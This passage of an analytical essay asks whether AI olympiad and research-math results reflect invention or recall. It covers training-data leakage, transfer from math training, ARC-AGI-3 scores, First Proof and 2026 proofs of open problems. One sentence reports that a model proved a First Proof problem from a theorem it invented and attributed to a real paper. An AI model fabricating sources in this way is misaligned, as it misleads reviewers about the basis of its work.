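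Later knowledge still gets into the training data because archives contain wrongly dated documents and modern editors add introductions to old books. The talkie model, for example, gave some correct details about the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations. To measure this leakage, *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) asked models about 2,344 historical events. Correct answers about events after the cut-off reveal leakage, but wrong answers are evidence against it only if the model can answer similar questions about earlier events.

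Hindsight can also affect which documents survive. In a forum discussion under a comment by eqmvii, the writer gwern pointed out that people may have preserved and scanned certain texts because they turned out to be on the right track towards relativity. A model trained on them would get a hint unavailable to scientists at the time.

If these problems could be solved, a rediscovery would be very strong evidence of invention. The failures so far are weak evidence against invention, because the models tested are so limited. No one has run the test with a frontier-scale model, and the main obstacle may be the supply of old text. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of it, enough to train a model about as capable as the first version of ChatGPT.

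Researchers can apply the same idea to current models by using discoveries made after the models' training ended. *InquiTree* (2026) turned scientific papers into research tasks and found that AI agents did worse on papers published after their cut-off dates. Remembering the older papers is a likely reason, but the newer ones may also pose harder problems.

Researchers can also disguise old discoveries. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues restate landmark ideas as puzzles without their usual terminology. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) showed an open 20-billion-parameter model pairs of explanations from five episodes and asked which explanation in each pair reinterpreted the existing theory. The model chose correctly 87% of the time when it saw the real names and 48% of the time, no better than guessing, when the names were disguised.

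The paper concludes that the model behaved as if it were recalling the episodes. But two of the five episodes were made up for the experiment, so the model could not have recalled them, and its accuracy on those also fell, from 83% to 25%. The names probably helped the model both understand the questions and remember the answers.

### Invention as a matter of degree

One objection to all these experiments is that no boundary separates invention from recall. Mathematicians build new proofs out of old ones, so invention may only mean combining ideas that are further apart. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* notes that many discoveries joined existing facts in a way nobody had recognised. In May 2026, an AI disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős. The computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan, quoted by 张, called the disproof a real conceptual advance that introduced small new abstractions while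 still bringing together ideas from the literature.

Even if the objection is right, the experiments remain useful because they can measure how far a model gets beyond what it has seen. *OMEGA* already varies the difficulty of problems and the number of methods they combine. Researchers could also vary the cut-off date of the training data and find the earliest date at which a model makes a discovery. They could also count the hints a model needs to solve a single hard problem and compare that with the number students need.

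The result would be a curve showing how often a model succeeds as problems get further from known methods. The success rate would quickly fall to zero for a system that relied on close matches but decline slowly for a more inventive one. Researchers would have to fix the measure of distance before the test. Otherwise a sceptic could claim that any problem the model solved had been close to known methods.

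Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that some invention does differ in kind. Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, accepts that AI is rapidly mastering deduction, and that a language model could plausibly have derived the consequences of general relativity from Einstein's assumptions. But Einstein had very little data to generalise from, and nobody can deduce a theory's starting assumptions, because deduction starts from them. Forming them takes what Zahavy calls a jump, which he believes language models are structurally unable to make.

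If he is right, a model of any size should fail every problem that requires new assumptions. Olympiad problems can't test this, because each question states the assumptions.

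## Whether skill at mathematics carries over to other reasoning

People who do well at mathematics contests often do well in mathematical careers, so it seems natural to expect an AI system with a gold-medal score to be good at other things too. This expectation depends on transfer, in which training or skill on one kind of task improves performance on another. A medal alone can't show transfer, but researchers can look for it by training a model on mathematics and testing it on something else, or by giving a model that excels at olympiads an unfamiliar kind of task.

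### What olympiad scores predict in people

In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) followed the careers of the 4,710 people who competed at the IMO between 1981 and 2000. After allowing for country and year, they found that each extra point out of 42 was associated with a one-percentage-point higher chance of earning a mathematics doctorate, 2.6% more publications and 4.3% more citations. Only about 22% of contestants earned such a doctorate, so a ten-point difference in score matters a good deal. Points on the harder problems predicted later success better than those on the easier ones. Gold medallists with a doctorate were about fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal as graduates of the ten leading doctoral programmes.

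Agarwal and Gaule treated this link as an open question because mathematicians also have to form concepts and hypotheses and, unlike olympiad contestants, can take their time, read the literature and ask colleagues. Their study measured success only within mathematics, so it doesn't show that medallists reason better than other people about medicine or law.

Even among people, those with the same olympiad score can have very different careers. Contestants from low-income countries later published 34% less than contestants from high-income countries with the same score, and received 56% fewer citations. Poorer opportunities are a likely reason. Agarwal and Gaule also considered whether contestants from poorer countries had trained harder, in which case their scores would overstate their mathematical ability, but noted that rich countries presumably have better training camps and materials.

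Heavy training is a much more serious concern with AI models, because developers train them on enormous amounts of contest material. Suppose that a score is the sum of general ability and contest practice, and that the two are unrelated. If a solver scores 10 points above the average of its group, the best linear estimate of its advantage in general ability is

10 × V(ability) / (V(ability) + V(practice)),

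where V is the variance, a measure of how much something differs within the group. If ability accounts for nine tenths of the variation among students, the estimate is 9 points. If it accounts for only one tenth among AI models, because some have had far more practice than others, the estimate is 1 point. These shares are made up, but they show how a score can predict general ability well in people and badly in machines.

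### Training on mathematics and testing on other subjects

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 open models trained to reason. Many were much better at mathematics than the models they were built from, but no better, or worse, at other tasks. The training method seemed to matter most. Models trained by reinforcement learning usually kept or improved their other skills, while models trained to imitate written solutions often lost some.

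To check this, Huan and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on about 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy imitated a stronger model's correct solutions. The other wrote its own solutions and earned a reward when the final answer was right.

| Test | Before training | After imitation | After rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 13.0% | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| GPQA (science) | 42.6% | 55.9% | 57.7% |
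| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7% | 68.6% | 65.4% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2% | 42.3% | 70.0% |
| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | 10.0% | 1.7% | 28.2% |

The Transferability Index summarises these results. It is the average relative gain on a group of tests divided by the average relative gain in mathematics, times 100. The relative gain on each test is the gain divided by the original score. On other reasoning tests, the index was 79.6 for the model trained with rewards and 68.6 for the one trained by imitation. On tests that need little reasoning, it was 29.3 and −41.2 respectively.

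The index exaggerates gains when the starting score is low. The model trained with rewards raised its score by 511% on ACPBench, compared with 37% on LiveCodeBench. ACPBench alone supplies about 87% of the model's total relative gain on the four other reasoning tests, and without it the index would be about 15. The low starting score is also doubtful, because *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 54.3% for the same base model on ACPBench.

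The harm from imitation showed when Huan and colleagues asked both trained models for a resignation email. They looked for tokens that the original model would have ranked lower, and found 14 in the response of the model trained with rewards and 158 in that of the model trained by imitation, including six uses of "Wait". The second model had learned to deliberate as if it were solving a mathematics problem, even when writing an email.

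Reinforcement learning doesn't reliably preserve other skills, though. Cheng, Huang and colleagues used it to train two models on the same mathematics problems. Qwen3-14B-Base rose from 42.4% to 47.3% on GPQA and from 54.3% to 66.1% on ACPBench, but fell from 30.9% to 22.7% at using software tools and from 66.2% to 59.6% at following instructions. Gemma 3 12B changed in the opposite direction on three of these four tests, falling to 35.9% on GPQA and 65.0% on ACPBench and rising from 43.3% to 52.6% at using tools. Gemma's mathematics hardly improved, from 25.9% to 28.4% on AIME 2024, so there was little new skill to carry over.

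Cheng, Huang and colleagues think mathematics training changes which strategies a model tries. For example, before training, a model might calculate in 30% of its attempts at a new task, search systematically in 20% and rely on remembered facts in 50%. Mathematics training favours the first two. In the idealised case that the team analysed, the trained model uses only those two, in the same ratio as before, so it calculates 60% of the time and searches 40%. It therefore picks the right strategy twice as often if the task requires a search, but never if the task requires remembered facts.

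The change in the real Qwen model was milder. Over 240 questions, with up to 16 answers to each, the average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that hadn't appeared in the original model's 16 attempts at the same question, so training also led the model to use some strategies that had been rare or absent.

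### Skills that need their own practice

Whether training carries over also depends on the subject of the test. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) built Guru, a collection of 92,000 training problems in six fields, and trained Qwen2.5 models on 3,000 problems from one field at a time. Scores in mathematics, programming and science tended to improve even when the training problems came from another field. Scores on logic puzzles, questions about tables and predicting what a program will do improved mainly when the models trained on the same kind of problem. The Guru team suggested that pretraining had already covered the first three fields well, so almost any training could bring out what the model knew.

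In one experiment, they trained one model on mathematics problems of mixed difficulty and another mostly on hard ones. The model trained mostly on hard problems did better on AIME 2024 (21.7% compared with 15.8%) but worse on HumanEval, a fairly easy programming test (73.1% compared with 82.3%). The two models did about equally well on a harder programming test.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in *When Domains Interact*, with a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Base, and 5,000 training problems per subject. The logic problems were about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. The table shows the gains in percentage points.

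| Trained on | Mathematics test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

Training on logic puzzles about liars and truth-tellers improved the model's mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did, but training on mathematics did little for its logic. If the two relied on a common reasoning skill, training on either should improve the other. The results fit better with the idea that the model had learned a lot of mathematics in pretraining and needed only a little more training to use it. Random rewards improved a related Qwen model's mathematics in Shao and colleagues' work, probably for a similar reason.

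The gain of 9.0 points in science may have come from the model learning to finish its answers properly, rather than from better scientific reasoning. The science test, GPQA, has four options per question, so guessing would score about 25%. The model started at about 11%, presumably because many of its responses contained no usable answer, and reached only 19.6% after training on mathematics.

The order of training also mattered. A model trained only on science scored 38.3% on GPQA. Training on mathematics first raised the score to 40.8%, but training on mathematics afterwards lowered it to 25.4%.

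Training on puzzles can also make a model better at hard mathematics. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) gave a model with 7 billion parameters extra training on puzzles and no further mathematics problems. The share of hard olympiad-style problems it could solve in at least one of 32 attempts rose from 16% to 36%. Imitating puzzle solutions seemed to teach it useful types of reasoning steps, which reinforcement learning then combined into longer chains of calculating and checking. This is good evidence that habits of reasoning can transfer, at least to a subject the model already knew something about.

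Other papers report smaller gains. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026) reports that small models trained with rewards for mathematics kept or slightly improved their scores in general logic and programming. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) finds that such training preserves a model's other skills better than training by imitation does, but brings limited gains outside mathematics.

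Skill at mathematics may not carry over even to closely related reasoning. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) tested how well models write and check proofs about abstract symbols, where mathematical knowledge is of little use. OpenAI's o4-mini, which had scored 99.5% on AIME 2025, consistently ranked in the bottom half of the 24 models. On one proof-writing task it scored 6% and o3 scored 22%, although the two had done almost equally well on the AIME. Models often planned these proofs well but made mistakes in the formal steps, so part of the difficulty was the unfamiliar notation.

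Most of these training experiments used small models and a few thousand to tens of thousands of problems in a single subject, while leading developers train much larger models on many subjects at once. The experiments show that training on mathematics can improve other skills, weaken them or leave them unchanged. They don't show how much of a leading model's skill at programming, for example, came from its mathematics training.

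### Scores that rise and fall together

Models that are better at mathematics are usually better at other things too. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.68 between models' rankings on benchmarks in different categories, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The median was only slightly higher, at 0.79, for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied principal component analysis to models' scores on many benchmarks. This method finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation among models, which in this case was about half. The weights were all positive and fairly similar, including 0.28 for a mock AIME, 0.30 for GPQA and 0.23 for a test of repairing software. One could treat this sum as a measure of general ability, much as psychologists do with the common factor in human intelligence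 tests.

Epoch AI described two explanations for such a factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it makes the model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all.

Benchmark scores would look much the same whether or not skill at mathematics carried over to other reasoning. A company's three successive models might score 20%, 50% and 80% in both mathematics and programming. The correlation would be perfect, but the company may have trained each skill separately, and the programming scores would then have been the same without the mathematics training. Finding out whether one skill improves another requires changing the training in one and measuring the other, as the training experiments did.

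The spread of model release dates also inflates the correlations between benchmark scores. A model from 2025 will beat one from 2019 on almost any two tests, however little the tests have in common. Epoch AI noted that rankings might differ more between benchmarks that cover only recent models.

A second, much weaker component in Epoch's data separated Anthropic's Claude models from the rest. The Claude models tended to do well at using computers and worse at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI took this as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on practical programming and this had not made its models exceptional at mathematics. The *ADELE technical blog* objects to this kind of analysis more generally, arguing that the usual benchmarks cover too few kinds of task and that a theory with only one to three underlying abilities conflicts with how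 uneven models' abilities are.

Epoch AI suggested a better test: find an unusual benchmark that developers have not trained for and see whether scores on it follow the general factor. It is hard to know what a model has seen in training, but in March 2026 a set of new games came close to being such a benchmark.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games from ARC Prize, an organisation co-founded by François Chollet. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The player has to work out what each action does by trying it, guess what counts as winning and plan how to get there. In one game, the player moves through a maze with guards and moving patrols. The games require no specialist knowledge. ARC Prize tested them on about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles, and reports that people can solve all of them.

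The games differ from olympiad problems in the ways that matter to Chollet's definition of intelligence, because the player must learn a new skill from little experience. The leading models' scores changed very quickly in 2026, as the table shows. All the figures except the March score come from ARC Prize's results page.

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | about 0.3% |
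| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.95% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.1% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100% |

GPT-5.4 earned nearly full marks on the 2026 USAMO, and both July models got perfect scores on the 2026 IMO problems.

These percentages depend on how many moves a model takes, so they are not shares of games solved. For each level a model completes, ARC Prize divides the human baseline number of moves by the model's number and squares the result. A model that needs twice as many moves as the baseline gets a quarter of the credit for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. A low score can therefore mean that the model failed to finish or that it finished in many more moves than the baseline.

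Models probably got the low scores mainly because they didn't understand the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that leading models tend to play about as efficiently as people once they have worked out a game's rules. On 96% of levels, Astra at its highest reasoning effort used fewer moves than the median for people who completed the level. ARC Prize had expected machines to keep needing many more moves than people even after they could win.

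Astra's score depended heavily on how ARC Prize ran the test. In the Standard setting, which is the same for every company's models, a model keeps only the notes it writes from one move to the next. In the Provider Adapter setting, the software also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. The next table shows the scores at different levels of reasoning effort.

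| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra needed little extra effort when its earlier reasoning was preserved, but without that reasoning it scored 62.7% even at maximum effort. ARC Prize believes that a future general AI should be able to solve the games in the Standard setting. But human players also remember their earlier thinking from one move to the next, so the Provider Adapter, which preserves reasoning, may be the fairer comparison with people.

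The July scores probably came from the Standard setting, because ARC Prize did not announce that it would report both settings until it published Astra's results. If so, the comparable scores are 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 and 62.7%, not 99.95%, for Astra. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) adds that, for lack of time, ARC Prize tested the model on the games at high effort but not at the maximum. More effort might have raised the score.

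Even with these allowances, the July results are strong evidence against simply inferring general reasoning ability from olympiad results. Claude Opus 5 could prove theorems that nearly all the world's best young mathematicians fail to prove, but it did badly at games that ordinary people learn by playing. Less than six weeks later, Astra closed nearly half of this gap in the Standard setting and almost all of it in the Provider Adapter setting, so the gap was not a lasting limit of language models.

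We can't tell from the scores why the gap narrowed so quickly. Astra may have had better general reasoning, or OpenAI may have trained it on similar games. ARC Prize had published 25 demonstration games, so developers could see what kind of task to prepare for. If OpenAI did train it on similar games, Chollet would give Astra less credit, because his definition takes practice into account. Astra's efficiency on the hidden games is still impressive, since it had to work out the rules of each one. ARC Prize reports that Astra wrote itself notes in an algebraic shorthand, recording where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make in what order. This looks like a habit carried over from mathematics, though Astra could equally have picked it up from programming.

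Results from other models give some support to the idea that the skill needs separate work. ARC-AGI-2, an older test from the same organisation, uses coloured-grid puzzles. Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on the puzzles and 2.6% on the games, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 83.9% and 72.4%. Differences in the test setting may explain part of the gap on the games. Several other models released in the autumn also scored below 6% on the games, including a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash that scored 78.1% on the puzzles.

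ARC Prize called Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation but did not claim that Astra was a general intelligence. Like olympiad problems, the games all have fixed rules, definite goals and a solution.

### Longer practical tasks

Practical work is often less tidy than a game or a contest. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete, mostly software tasks. It defines a task's length as the time a skilled person would need, then estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. For the leading models, this length rose from about an hour in early 2025 to many hours in 2026.

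Practical skill has therefore grown quickly over the same period as olympiad skill. This suggests that AI reasoning may be becoming more general, but the evidence has the same weakness as the benchmark correlations. OpenAI and other developers trained their models for software work as well as mathematics, so the two skills could have improved together without either helping the other.

### The doubts of Marcus and Davis

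In *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?* (2025), published days after the two companies announced their gold-medal results, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who once came sixth in the USAMO, called the results "awfully impressive". But neither company had explained why its system did so much better than earlier language models, so Marcus and Davis saw little reason to assume that the methods would work on other kinds of problem. They also asked whether the methods made the systems worse at anything else.

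Marcus and Davis thought the style of OpenAI's proofs might be a clue that the system was not simply a standard language model. Language models normally write smooth, textbook-like prose, but these proofs read like a mathematician talking informally, with frequent muttered reassurances. That possibility made them doubt OpenAI's claim that its techniques were general.

Later general models from both companies also did well on tasks very different from olympiad mathematics, including ARC-AGI-3. This removes much of the worry that only a narrow specialist could reach gold-medal level in mathematics. The techniques behind the 2025 medals may not be responsible for these results, because the companies had a year to add other training. In the later experiments, however, training on mathematics made some of the small models worse at programming, using tools or following instructions.

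Marcus and Davis's forecast about mathematics turned out badly. Eric Schmidt, former head of Google, had predicted that AI would produce "world-class mathematicians" within a year, which they called "pure fantasy". They pointed out that an AI system had proved only one theorem of even middling importance on its own, the Robbins conjecture in 1996. Ten months after they wrote this, an AI disproved Erdős's conjecture, and solutions to other famous problems followed before the end of 2026. Their more cautious point has held up better. The public evidence in July 2025 gave no good reason to expect that a system with a gold medal would also be good at unfamiliar tasks, and the ARC-AGI-3 scores of July 2026 supported this view.

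## From contest problems to open research problems

Unlike an IMO contestant, a mathematician working on an open problem can't be sure that the statement is true or that any known method will settle it, and has no set time limit. Researchers also choose their own questions and often need to define new concepts before they can make progress. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, consider finding good conjectures and definitions at least as important as proving theorems, but they have no concrete proposal for testing how good AI systems are at doing so. The evidence so far is mostly about proving or disproving statements that people have already written down.

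### The cautions of 2025

Several mathematicians warned against reading too much into the gold medals of July 2025. Emily Riehl wrote in Scientific American that a research problem can take "nine years, rather than nine hours". When she asked chatbots about her own field, they were usually right on standard topics but subtly wrong on cutting-edge ones. Every model she tried wrongly applied a fact about ordinary categories (a kind of abstract structure) to certain infinite-dimensional ones. A system that recalls a familiar result without checking its conditions would make this mistake. Riehl also quoted Kevin Buzzard, who said that when he arrived at Cambridge as a student with an IMO gold medal, he was "in no position to help" the research mathematicians there.

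Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, similarly noted that IMO contestants spend an average of an hour and a half on each problem, while good research takes months or years (quoted in Willison, 2025). He asked whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem, was clearly on the horizon, and answered "Obviously not". He thought the obstacles for AI probably included long-term planning, consistency, unclear rewards and a lack of training data, but added that some or all of them might soon disappear, or might already have done so.

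The proof came sixteen months later, but it doesn't settle whether Litt was wrong about what a gold medal showed in July 2025. That depends on what AI systems could do in the meantime and how they did it.

### Solutions that were already in print

Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom catalogues on a website. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that Bloom hoped modern methods would resolve the more obscure problems and leave a core of difficult ones. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". According to The Decoder, other OpenAI researchers repeated the claim.

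Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. GPT-5 had found published papers that already solved the problems, which the website listed as open only because Bloom didn't know of those papers. Weil deleted the post.

Finding these papers was useful, since an old result may be phrased very differently from the problem it solves. But it was not evidence that GPT-5 could prove anything new. The episode also showed that a model could answer a problem labeled "open" by recalling a published solution, since a forgotten paper may be in its training data.

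### Ten unpublished problems

The First Proof project was designed to avoid this. In February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues released *First Proof*, a paper with ten questions that had come up in their own research. They had solved all ten but had never published the answers, which they kept encrypted for a week while others tried the questions.

Harvey's (2026) *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 'Impossible' Math Problems* reports that public models solved two of the ten problems. OpenAI believed that an unreleased model had solved at least five, after withdrawing a claim to a sixth. This first round had no formal marking, and it was hard to tell how much people had helped. Silicon Reckoner's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* quotes OpenAI as admitting that its staff sometimes suggested retrying strategies that had looked fruitful in earlier attempts. Knowing which unfinished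 approach deserves more work is a large part of research, so this help may have mattered a great deal.

For the second round, in June 2026, the organisers ran the systems themselves and allowed no human input. They asked mathematicians for unpublished problems that needed a nonstandard idea and had a proof of at most eight pages. They first tested several public models on the candidate problems, with a 30-minute limit, and dropped two problems because the answer followed quickly from existing papers. These models solved none of the ten problems the organisers chose. Two or three experts reviewed each AI solution without knowing which system had written it.

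Seven of the ten problems were solved by at least one system, counting solutions that needed only minor revisions. A third round followed in October, with proofs of up to 12 pages, and First Proof (2026) reports that every problem was solved by at least one system. The table compares an OpenAI model given a single prompt with ProofCouncil, an academic scaffold that queries several models.

| System | Solved in June | Cost in June | Solved in October | Cost in October |
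|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI model alone | 5 of 10 | $117 | 7 of 10 | $36 |
| ProofCouncil | 6 of 10 | about $3,200 | 9 of 10 | $1,888 |

The June reviews are especially useful because they describe how the systems solved the problems. Problem 2 came from Richard Schwartz, who had settled a nearly fifty-year-old conjecture about Möbius bands, the loops made by twisting a strip of paper and gluing its ends. Schwartz restated the result for a different kind of surface so that nobody could just quote his theorem, and wrote beforehand that he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution unlike his own. Three systems solved the problem by translating his published proof. Some kept his terminology and even his labels without crediting him for the argument.

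The solution to Problem 5 was more original. The problem was whether a heat equation with random disturbances can have more than one long-run equilibrium. The mathematicians who posed it had needed four to five weeks and a team with different specialities to solve it. ProofCouncil proved that there is at most one, using a known lemma differently from the mathematicians and getting a stronger intermediate result. All three reviewers rated the proof essentially flawless.

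Problem 3 fell in between. The mathematicians who wrote it considered their main idea to be a connection between a question in probability and a conjecture almost forty years old. ProofCouncil missed the connection but proved a new family of cases by another method. Every system failed on Problem 4, which is about maps between four-dimensional boxes. OpenAI's model deduced the result from a theorem it had invented and attributed to a real paper.

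Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reports that the models were particularly good at finding obscure references and trying familiar techniques in new settings. One model carried out a strategy that the problem's authors had considered but found too tedious. This is still recalling techniques, although they come from research papers and few students would know them.

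First Proof excludes memorised answers well, but as in a contest, each problem has a solution, and the solution is short. The same is true of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard problems from Epoch AI with answers that software can check. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 97.6% on Tier 4, the hardest level, in September 2026. A test can't measure much further progress once the best model gets nearly everything right. Open problems don't have this limitation, and a model can't have memorised their solutions unless somebody has overlooked a paper that contains one.

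### The unit distance conjecture

In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture of Erdős about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

A square grid is a good start. If neighbouring points are one unit apart, a point far from the edges has 12 others at distance 5. Four are in the same row or column, and eight are three steps in one direction and four in the other, because 3² + 4² = 5². Shrinking the grid by a factor of five turns these distances into 1, which gives about six pairs per point. Choosing a distance other than 5 can give more pairs, but in a grid the number per point grows extremely slowly as n increases.

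Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better. He expected that, for every positive ε, the number of pairs would be less than n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. The disproof means that, for some fixed positive ε, there are arrangements with at least n^(1+ε) pairs for arbitrarily large n.

Jacob Tsimerman, one of the year's Fields Medallists, had once tried and failed to disprove the conjecture, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*. OpenAI says its system found the disproof autonomously. The proof is only 18 pages long because it can cite a deep, already known theorem. It therefore looks like a combination of distant ideas, although it also introduces some small new abstractions.

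### A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture

The Jacobian conjecture is about maps made of polynomials, which take a list of numbers and return another list of the same length. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or shrinks volume near each point. Where the determinant isn't zero, the map can be undone locally, since nearby inputs give different outputs. The conjecture stated that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the whole map can be undone.

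With a single variable, this is easy to prove. A polynomial whose slope is always 2 has the form 2x + b, and anyone can recover x from it. In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample with three variables. It sends (x, y, z) to three numbers:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere, but the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all map to (−1/4, 0, 0), so knowing the output isn't enough to identify the input. A reader can check this with school arithmetic.

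Finding the map was much harder than checking it. Terence Tao's blog post *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (What's new, 2026) explains that the determinant of a map like this could contain 1,329 terms besides the constant, all of which have to cancel. Three general polynomials of this degree have only 360 coefficients to adjust. Tao thought it highly unlikely that a brute-force search would find such a map.

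Mathematicians later found a geometric explanation, which starts from multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. For example,

(t − 1)(t² − 5t + 6) = (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3).

The linear factor of the cubic could equally be t − 1, t − 2 or t − 3. Three different inputs therefore give the same output, so the multiplication can't be undone overall. It can be undone locally, given a rule that fixes how the two factors are scaled. If the cubic changes very slightly, its roots move only a little, and the root near 1 must still belong to the linear factor.

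The last and hardest step is to turn these pairs of factors into ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao keeps only the pairs that satisfy two equations and shows that three coordinates describe them all. The calculation works for one special kind of choice, and Tao had no completely satisfying geometric reason for it.

In this explanation, the counterexample is a new combination of classical tools. The explanation came afterwards, so Claude Fable, the model that found the counterexample, may have reached it another way, such as through a long and well-directed search. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed the result independently with a proof-checking program. They note that the announcement credits Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable with work leading to the counterexample. People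 therefore chose the problem, but the announcement does not specify how much they guided the search.

### From ten results to the Riemann hypothesis

In August 2026, OpenAI published solutions to ten problems in fields such as geometry, group theory and the theory of computation. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, no one had made progress on the main question in each case for at least a decade. An early version of GPT-6 Astra found the solutions. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi writes that people then prepared the papers with the model's help, and that the model translated its results into Lean.

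Mathematicians had known that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart, and Julia Stadlmann had recently lowered this bound to 240. In September, OpenAI lowered it to 186 with Astra's help. This is progress on a problem that already had a well-developed method.

The zeros of the zeta function, the inputs at which it equals zero, determine how regularly the primes are spaced. The important zeros lie in the strip of complex numbers with real parts between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis is that their real parts are all exactly 1/2. For more than a century, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a thin region at the edge of this strip that narrows as the imaginary part grows.

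In October 2026, an OpenAI model proved that no nontrivial zero of the Riemann zeta function has a real part above 7/8. These zeros are symmetric about the centre line of the critical strip, so none has a real part below 1/8 either, and the proof rules out a quarter of the strip. The number of primes below x therefore differs from the standard estimate by at most roughly x^(7/8). For x = 10^16, that bound is about 10^14, ignoring smaller factors, compared with about 10^8 under the full Riemann hypothesis.

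Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, examined how original the 199-page proof is. The proof contains a new sieve, a tool for counting primes by filtering out other numbers, and its stated contribution is to make two existing methods of comparison work together. One commentator they quote saw little originality in it, but the mathematician Frank Calegari said nobody had imagined that such a result was possible without the Riemann hypothesis itself. A proof can evidently combine known methods and still produce a result that experts thought was out of reach.

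It is harder to say how much people guided this proof. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results OpenAI released that day came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. But Leech and colleagues point out that this proof did not come from the standard procedure, and that OpenAI published the prompts for only ten results.

In November 2026, Alpöge and Claude proved the full Riemann hypothesis, and Lean checked the proof. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge as saying he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". AIAIAI.FYI's *Math* reports that the Clay Institute had not decided who should receive its million-dollar prize for a proof, because its rules predate AI. Lean can verify that a proof is correct, but experts still have to judge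 how new its ideas are.

The invariant subspace problem followed in December. It asks whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, which is a kind of infinite matrix, maps some smaller closed subspace, other than zero alone, into itself, as a rotation of ordinary space does with its axis. According to the Spanish blog *Matemáticas y sus fronteras*, an internal Anthropic model built an operator with no such subspace, and the paper is only five pages long. The proof is a construction, a kind of task at which earlier models had often failed in olympiad combinatorics.

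### The problems that models failed to solve

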